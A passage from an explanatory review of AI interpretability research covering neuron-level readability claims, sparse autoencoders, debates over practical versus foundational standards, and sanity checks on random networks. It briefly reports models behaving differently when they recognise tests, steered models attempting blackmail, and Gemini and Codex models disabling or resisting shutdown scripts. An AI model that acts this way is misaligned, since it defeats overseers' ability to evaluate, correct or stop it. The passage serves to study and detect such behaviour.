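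Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two, so that the sparse model could explain the ordinary one. Rudin's objection applies to this approach, because the explanation comes from a second model and may not match the model it explains.

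### The neuron for cats and cars

If Cammarata is right, much of this expense is unnecessary. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they misread a few famous examples. He had helped produce those examples. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper he wrote with Chris Olah and others, presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

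Looking again at the same images, Cammarata noticed that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. He now calls it a V-shape neuron. This description predicts how the neuron should respond to other pictures, so those pictures could disprove it. Head Topics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's muzzle or a snail's shell. The dobermann helps test the description because a general detector of animal faces would presumably respond to it.

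Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. This matters for anyone intervening on such a neuron. Cammarata might well find a link between postcode and renting in the bank's polysemantic neuron, such as living in a city centre, but setting the neuron to zero would still remove both signals.

The essay also questions the evidence for superposition. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later layer uses that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

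Cammarata's broader evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on weak tools and on the architecture, the way the layers connect. When he retrained the model with architectural improvements that are now standard, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He then varied the model's size by a factor of 300. Under superposition, a smaller network should combine more unrelated concepts. He instead found that smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger model had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

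An older result gives some support to the part about architecture. When Anthropic changed the activation function in a language model, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, notes that the change may have made other features harder to find. A count of readable neurons wouldn't reveal such a loss.

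### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends to cases close to those it already handles, and then to cases close to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. In another model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr", to some encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words in both.

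With enough ingenuity, a person can find a link between almost any two things, so a story about a neuron that has already been trained is fairly weak evidence. Cammarata got better evidence by retraining the original InceptionV1 and tracking the least readable neurons he could find. During training, they spread into neighbouring concepts rather than distant ones.

He also gives an estimate for a modern language model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in recent language models usually compute

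a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the list of numbers entering the layer, g and u are two sets of weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The first part acts as a gate. If it receives 3 and the second part is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second part is −2, the activation is −5.7. If the gate receives −3, the activation stays close to zero either way. The neuron then adds a × w to the model's running state, where w is a fixed list of numbers, so a negative activation subtracts exactly what a positive one adds.

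A neuron's positive and negative activations can occur on quite different texts, which is a good reason to study the two signs separately. Counting them separately also gives a higher percentage than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent of each other, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole.

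Cammarata acknowledges that the number is rough, because it depends on how far down he looks into weak activations and on what he counts as one thing. For example, one neuron's strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but occurred where the next word was "boat". An earlier tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata says he gave a number because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

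Comparing the 90% with the 1.7% from a 2023 OpenAI project is misleading, as the blogger thezvi points out, though readers have often done it. That project, which Cammarata worked on, used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. It examined a different model and counted whole neurons, but the main difference is the standard. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. A V-shape neuron could have an obvious function and still fail that test, if it were hard to predict from the words "V shapes" how strongly the neuron responds to each picture.

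A closer comparison comes from Cammarata, who re-examined GPT-2 XL with current AI tools and estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. Sampling error on 500 neurons is only about 4 percentage points either way. Since the model is the same, nearly all of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a more generous standard, but the published figures don't separate the two. The Anthropic experiment suggests that the standard matters a great deal, because it found clear hypotheses for 35% of neurons in an ordinary language model before GPT-4 existed.

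IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's new standard for a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This dispute is partly about definitions, so no percentage will settle it. A more useful test is whether a short description of a neuron predicts what the neuron does.

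### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, many neurons are grouped into experts, and a router sends each token to only a few experts.

They first tested whether the model needs all its activations. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts, or 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.0 (an invented figure), it would now be 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability than before. That is a modest decline after removing so many activations. But loss is an average over a lot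 of text, so a small rise can hide a large change in some rare behaviour, and auditors are often looking for rare behaviour.

Next, Tigges and colleagues studied what the neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it. They then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Activations on two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. A majority of neurons had a single mode, or one mode that mattered far more than the others. The exceptions include a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

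They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was lenient because the comparison was with random text. The description "Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded only to ski resorts in Colorado, because random text rarely mentions either. Passages about Denver's city council would be a harder test of that description.

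In a second test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with values that a model had guessed for each token from the description. The guesses reversed 73% of the reversible damage. If switching the neuron off had raised the loss by 0.010, and the best possible repair would have removed 0.008 of that, the guesses removed about 0.006. This is much stronger evidence than the first test, because a description has to be right about both when the neuron activates and how strongly. It applies only where the neuron is strongly active, though. Tigges and colleagues found that the strongest activations have the most influence on the model and are the easiest to describe.

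In a third test, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. This confirms that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but it can't show that the descriptions are complete. A V-shape neuron, for example, would fire strongly at V shapes even if it also responded to something else.

### Larger models need more neurons

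All the sparsity results in the companion paper come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep.

In every family of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, the share of neurons needed fell as the models got larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

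| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

At one second per neuron, a person would need about four hours to read the labels for a single token in the smallest Gemma 3 model, and 79 hours in the largest. A question about a particular answer may involve far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs, and used neurons to trace the steps behind individual predictions. As models grow, each neuron may become narrower and easier to name, as Cammarata argues. But the number of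 neurons that someone has to take into account also keeps growing, which goes against the hope that large models get easier to read as a whole.

The same post questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active on every token. If its neurons are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. A more efficient rule that ranks all the neurons together needs 12%. These corrections are fairly large, though 12% is still a small share.

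inneratom-ai also suspects that the router deserves some of the credit for how selective the neurons look. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the result may not carry over.

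This was the group's first post on LessWrong, a discussion site, and nobody has reviewed it formally. It also doesn't test the essay's best-known number, 90%, because counting how many neurons a model needs doesn't show how many jobs each one has. The group plans a separate labelling study to test that figure.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Anthropic, whose researchers did the most to popularise SAEs, published its own reassessment on 23 November. Most researchers who study neurons look at which texts activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also look at what a neuron contributes once it is active. They use the J-lens to translate its fixed output, the list w in the formula above, into words.

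One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" on both a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and a prompt about the author of a Gospel (John's). The neuron looks like a mixture when judged only by its inputs, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output blended two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since it can hold even for a neuron that adds "John" for many unrelated reasons. The finding would help an engineer who wants to know what a neuron did to an answer more than one who wants to know why the neuron was active.

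Shone and Dunlap also tested two other objections to neurons. One is that the same concept may take a different form in each layer, so researchers would have to start again at every layer. When they moved the outputs of neurons to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The other objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. They found that this was true, and they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, most of the neurons involved stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow how the model recalled it. A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests the use of neurons for detection and auditing.

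### From labelled neurons to an understood model

Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how the neurons work together, and several critics disagree with Cammarata over this. According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda worries that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does but will struggle to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and researchers could not predict this from either label. Nanda called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

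*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, just as a person can know most words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument in it.

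Potts and Hilton made these comments before the companion paper came out. Its results counter the criticism that the essay is only a hunch, at least for strong activations in one model, but they don't address Nanda's point about combinations. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He also expects the work to get easier, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword. He then suggests, calling the idea highly speculative, that studying a network's own neurons and circuits might be most of what interpretability needs. The evidence so far concerns single neurons and small groups of them, and doesn't test either idea.

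Neurons are also only part of a language model. Researchers need another method for the attention heads, which move information between words. A description of neurons alone would leave out how the quotation-mark circuit finds its opening mark. Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, seems to agree, forecasting on Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* that researchers will use different tools for neurons, attention and the model's running state.

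Goodfire sells interpretability products, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. That makes outside checks more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the results, especially since Arora and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers reached compatible conclusions about neurons.

Reading neurons directly also doesn't make the explanation system as simple as Rudin's list. Tigges and colleagues avoid training an SAE, but they rely on attribution tools, AI agents that run experiments and write descriptions, and a judge model that tests those descriptions. A defendant can check a rule list by hand, while a reader of Goodfire's descriptions has to trust several other models. Each description does concern a part of the original network, though, so anyone with a copy can switch that part off and see what changes.

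## Two views of progress: practical use and sound foundations

Goodfire's researchers ran three tests on their neuron descriptions, more than most papers on explanations report. Nauta and colleagues examined over 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences. One in three included only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few example explanations that looked sensible, and one in five reported testing the method with users.

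Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Their keyword search found about 18,000 papers, of which 0.7% included studies with people. The two counts differ mostly because they covered different kinds of papers. A keyword search picks up papers that only mention the topic or apply an existing method, whereas every paper in the older count introduced a new method, which needed justification.

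For a more recent count in *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By its answers, 77% of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% claimed to run a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. That accuracy is good enough for the 77% figure but unreliable for rare features. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 5% of the papers without one, about two-fifths of the user studies it counted would be errors. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

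In *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found a related imbalance in research on recommendation systems. Papers test whether a system meets its specification far more often than they test whether it works for its users. A bank with the same habits would check that its software computes LIME's weights correctly, but not whether the refused applicant could use them.

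Researchers who share this complaint disagree about the remedy. Some want to judge explanations by what people can do with them. Others think the field must first agree on what an explanation is and what properties it needs. The two groups overlap, since Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote a paper on each side. The disagreement is mainly about what to do first.

### Judging explanations by what people do with them

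Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Neel Nanda's interpretability team moved away from its goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team announced the change in December 2025, having made it over the past year. Its priority is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to turn out well, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years.

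Nobody can experiment on future models, so the team works on proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models where an experiment can show success or failure. A proxy task is good only if solving it would convince the researchers that they were closer to their real goal. In one such task, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to find it.

The team made this change largely because of its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured its progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, the two parts of the SAE's loss. Both improved, but the researchers couldn't say how low the error had to be, or what a lower error would allow anyone to do. They learned more from trying to use SAEs. They had expected classifiers built on SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't, as a later section describes. SAEs were still good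 at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

Models had also become more interesting to study. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. In the simplest version, researchers run a model on two prompts, one that suggests a test and one that doesn't, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

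v = h(test) − h(no test)

While the model answers new prompts, researchers subtract a vector v from each activation h, replacing it with h − αv, where α sets the strength. With this change, Sonnet misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAE features did no better. Google DeepMind takes this as evidence that partial understanding and simple tools can be enough.

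It therefore recommends first trying the method that takes the least effort. In one of the team's own studies, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on maths problems in a computer environment after being warned that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the environment's shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Instead of examining the model's activations, the researchers read its chain of thought (the working it writes out before acting) and suspected that two incompatible instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

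In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to a wider range of goals, including more accurate models and better medical decisions. They call work actionable if its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability. They rate work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well it shows that the action helps.

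The condition "would not otherwise have made" is hard to meet. Suppose the bank's engineer finds the postcode neuron and the bank retrains its model without postcodes. If a simple table of refusals by postcode would have led the bank to do the same, finding the neuron made no difference to that decision. This is why Orgad and colleagues object to comparing explanation methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". A method for changing a model's behaviour should beat prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), leave unrelated abilities intact, and work on more than one model.

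The tests differ for other audiences. An explanation for a doctor should help the doctor make better or faster decisions, make sense to someone with medical training, and stay much the same when the case changes slightly. For a regulator, a method should make oversight cheaper than a blunt measure such as pausing deployment. Few papers meet these standards. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

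### Agreeing on what an explanation is

Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin, think the field has worked in the wrong order, producing methods before deciding what they should achieve. They criticize methods that claim to help someone, and exempt research on model internals that aims only at scientific understanding. They don't ask for a pause on new methods. They describe four challenges: definitions, properties, evaluation and applications.

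The lack of definitions affects even well-known methods. In LIME, the closeness measure πₓ sets how quickly altered copies lose weight as they differ more from the applicant's case, but nobody has specified what this setting means for the explanation. Two banks could choose different values and give the same applicant different lists, and neither list would be wrong, because there is no agreed definition of what the list should contain. The sparsity penalty in an SAE has the same problem. Counterfactuals are better defined, because an explanation is wrong if it doesn't give the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

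A definition does not settle which properties an explanation needs. Faithfulness and completeness are usually among them. A heat map may correctly highlight a lesion that the radiologist had already seen in the mammogram, but not help with the diagnosis or with deciding what to do next.

The remaining challenges bring the argument close to the practical view. Moshkovitz and colleagues would let automatic scores, such as stability or sparsity, replace user studies only after experiments show that the scores track how well people do a particular task. They also want explanation systems to specify who may act on an explanation and what that person may change. For example, a developer can retrain the loan model, but a loan officer may only be able to overrule it.

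To find out how people use explanations in practice, they surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners, about two-thirds of them academics. Nine had used only readable models of the kind Rudin recommends. The main results cover the other 34, who had used methods that explain a model after training. Eighteen chose their method because it was easy to use or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because rigorous research supported it (they could give several reasons). Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four had run a user study. Yet 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

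The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. Still, it is worrying that so many reported a benefit when so many had no way to check it. Five assumed their explanations were correct because they matched their expectations, which is roughly what plausibility means. Readable models didn't remove the problem entirely, since three of the nine people who used only those models also said they couldn't check quality.

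Deep learning advanced for years without much theory, so explanations may not need foundations first. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress: rising accuracy on shared benchmarks. Explanation research has no such signal. Proxy tasks are an attempt to create one, and they work well when success is easy to recognise, as with a hidden goal that researchers planted. A proxy task for the refused loan applicant is harder to write, because someone must first decide whether the explanation should help her understand the refusal, contest it, or get a loan next year, and a different explanation might be best for each.

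### Three scientific standards

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of foundation in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They argue that explanations could reveal faults that accuracy scores miss, but only if claims about a model's internals meet the usual standards of science. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning a test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism and small changes to the input don't overturn it. It should also be predictive, giving correct expectations about cases nobody has examined yet.

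Their main example is a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the program outputs the masculine "el doctor". Suppose every doctor in its training text was a man and every man was a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. They could call it a doctor neuron, which would mean the program infers gender from profession, or a male neuron, which would not imply any bias. Both descriptions fit text like the training text, so repeating the analysis on such text can't show which is right. Testing sentences about a female doctor or a male nurse could, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions there.

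Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the standards. A concept bottleneck model must first predict concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray, and then base its answer on them. Attention explanations are based on the weights a model gives to different words. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations.

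| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family meets all three standards. The low mark for SAEs reflects evidence that their features depend on the text used to train them. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. But the table summarizes an argument, not results from a common test. Five of its twelve ratings are "maybe", and a family can contain both good and bad claims. For example, the quotation-mark circuit and the V-shape neuron both came with predictions that could have failed, whatever the general merits of the methods. Reproducibility also guarantees less than it seems to, because a method may find the same pattern every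 time even in a network with random weights, as the next section explains.

### Useful but false, correct but useless

The practical standard is less reliable for tools that work for the wrong reason. An engineer might believe that the translation program's neuron detects doctors and switch it off to remove the bias. The masculine default would disappear, and the edit would succeed by a simple measure of bias. But if the neuron actually detects men, the program would also start to mistranslate sentences that clearly refer to a male doctor. Orgad and colleagues would catch this by testing unrelated behaviour, but only if someone thought to include such sentences.

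The steering experiment on Sonnet has a similar weakness. Subtracting the vector may have revealed misbehaviour that the model was hiding, or it may have caused the 8% misbehaviour rate because the vector contained concepts related to misbehaviour. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility and considers it unlikely. But several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests, and they did not lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours under study. Researchers can't tell from the misbehaviour rate which vectors gave a more accurate picture of the model. They need an account of what each vector represents, and a prediction that would fail if the account were wrong.

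I would put the Gemini shutdown result between these cases.

An instruction that shutdown takes absolute precedence would stop a confused model from resisting, but it might also stop a model that understood the request and preferred to finish its work. The instruction is useful in either case, but its success would be weak evidence that the model was confused. Palisade Research also found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

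An explanation can satisfy a precise definition without being useful. A counterfactual might tell a loan applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger. This meets the definition and is faithful to the model, but she can't act on it. It could still help her contest the refusal, so its usefulness depends on what she wants. The reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is just as precisely defined, but Nanda's team spent months lowering it without learning what the improvement was good for.

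The two standards therefore catch different mistakes, but they overlap more than the debate suggests. For work that aims at understanding, Google DeepMind accepts a very small proxy task, in which researchers predict what an intervention will do and then try it. This is close to what Lee and colleagues mean by a predictive claim. Proxy tasks also need regular checking, because a lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark while missing every lie that isn't announced this way.

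### The case for curiosity

Some researchers think the practical view gives up too early on full understanding. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, appeared four days after the DeepMind announcement. The post compares a fix that works for unknown reasons to changing settings in broken software until the fault goes away. The fault may come back at any time, and nobody will know why. Future AI may differ greatly from current models, so a method that researchers understand is more likely to keep working, or at least to give a warning before it fails.

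The post also disputes the idea that ambitious work lacks a measure of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values guessed from their descriptions, or remove everything outside a circuit, and measure how much performance drops. A 2022 circuit for one simple behaviour contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the newer work, because OpenAI trained those models to be readable, while the older circuit came from an ordinary model. The post acknowledges this and adds that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

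A commenter asked what full understanding would mean, since a person can't hold every detail of a large model in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. If the aim is only a well-supported answer, the commenter saw little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one.

Others object to planning for usefulness at all. A commenter on the DeepMind post points out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years. David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks at Northeastern University, writes in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) that he answered a workshop question about the post with the story of Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise him as arguing that researchers should follow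 their curiosity because they don't yet know which techniques will prove useful.

The field's history gives this argument some support. Research in 2021 described part of a language model as a memory that matches patterns to stored information. The research made no practical recommendations, but later researchers used the idea to edit facts inside models. Even the steering experiment on Sonnet, the leading example of pragmatic interpretability, began when someone wondered what would happen if the model treated its situation as real use. Lindsey's team generally explores first and uses objective tasks as a final check. In another project, the team spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the activations that might make a model harder to manipulate.

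The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected work may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its researchers disagree about how much of it to do. The team argues that one more researcher joining the field would probably achieve more on a practical problem, because curiosity-driven work is already popular with people who enjoy it. It suggests exploring freely for about two weeks, then looking for a task that would confirm the findings, and moving on if none turns up. It makes an exception for groups like Lindsey's, which have early access to new models and are likely to find something interesting wherever they look.

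Orgad and colleagues take a milder position. They want researchers doing exploratory work to keep track of what their findings might make possible, without having to show a use straight away. That seems a reasonable compromise, though it leaves open how much exploration the field should fund. We can't judge that from the successful examples, because nobody has counted the curiosity-driven projects that led nowhere.

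## Whether explanations would look the same for an untrained model

Before training, the weights of our bank's loan model are random numbers. The model still turns an application into a score, so an engineer can run any explanation tool on it and get a result. Suppose the tool finds a postcode neuron in this untrained model that looks as convincing as the one in the trained model. The untrained model has learned nothing about lending, so its postcode neuron must come from something other than training, such as patterns in the applications or the way the tool works. The trained model's neuron may have the same source, so its convincing look is not evidence that the model learned it in training.

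Comparing a method's explanations of a trained and an untrained network is a null-model test. An untrained network still computes something, so a method can describe it accurately. LIME, for example, should show that some inputs raise the untrained network's score and others lower it, but its weights should differ between the two models. The test can expose a method that ignores what a model has learned. Passing it proves much less, because two explanations can differ and both be wrong.

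### Heat maps that ignored the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this test to heat maps over images. In one version, they compared the maps for a trained network with those for a network of the same design with random weights. In the other, they trained a network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that a handwritten zero might be labelled "seven". A network can memorise such labels, but they are unrelated to what the images show, so its heat maps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

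The maps from many methods barely changed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed both checks. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data, although they did well on other measures of quality. Guided backpropagation works back from the model's answer to the pixels, discarding negative signals. Guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a coarser map.

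Adebayo and colleagues also compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a model. The results looked alike. An edge detector would draw the same crisp outline of a bird whatever the model had answered, even though that outline seems a plausible explanation of the answer "bird".

It wasn't always clear whether a map had changed. Adebayo and colleagues used numerical measures of similarity, such as the rank correlation between pixels, and some of these measures detected differences between maps that looked nearly identical. Those differences don't help a doctor or a loan officer who only looks at the map.

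*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the random-weights test depends on the images. A digit on a blank background is the only thing in the picture, so an edge detector and a correct explanation would highlight much the same pixels. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The heat maps highlighted whichever object the network needed and differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) also found that every method it compared passed a test that fully randomised a simple network on synthetic images.

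These later results don't vindicate the original heat maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) points out that a map can't help anyone debug a model if it stays the same when the weights change. But the later results show that whether a method fails also depends on the model and the images, so it is a mistake to reject guided backpropagation everywhere because it failed on some pictures.

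### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on SAEs, the second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few features out of many. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

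- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with random weights that had the same average and spread as the originals
- a copy with random weights that kept the learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random numbers in place of every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

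For each SAE, they sampled 100 features and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it. They then gave the language model passages with certain tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

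In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, and Anthropic had found a clear difference in its early work on a one-layer model. The gap narrowed as the models grew, which is worrying because companies use SAEs on much larger models.

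Explanations may look similar for an untrained model because a feature that only picks out a word can be mistaken for a concept. In a model with every weight randomised, one feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Another was active on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and the name Hans Christian Andersen, and a researcher looking for a concept of religion could easily mistake it for one.

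A random network can keep words apart without having learned anything about them. Suppose the activations entering a layer are

x = Dz

where z lists the strengths of the concepts in a text and D holds their directions. If the layer multiplies x by random weights W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths in z haven't changed. In the toy network with directions for cats, loans and rain, a text with a loan strength of 2 would still have that strength, but along a new direction. An SAE can learn the new directions as it would the old ones. Real layers do more than multiply, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with nonlinear steps can also preserve this structure, or even strengthen it. They leave open which effect matters more in language models. Either would explain why the control failed, since the control removed the link between a word and its activations.

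The average scores also hid a difference between the models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. Entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all of the activation. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, while features in the random models continued to activate on one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. One appears to respond to house numbers in European addresses, whatever the number is, and its description scored 0.957.

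So the study gives no reason to dismiss that feature, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. But their results mean that a high average score is poor evidence for any particular feature, because an SAE could achieve that score by finding thousands of features like "Stark".

### Random parts inside the tool

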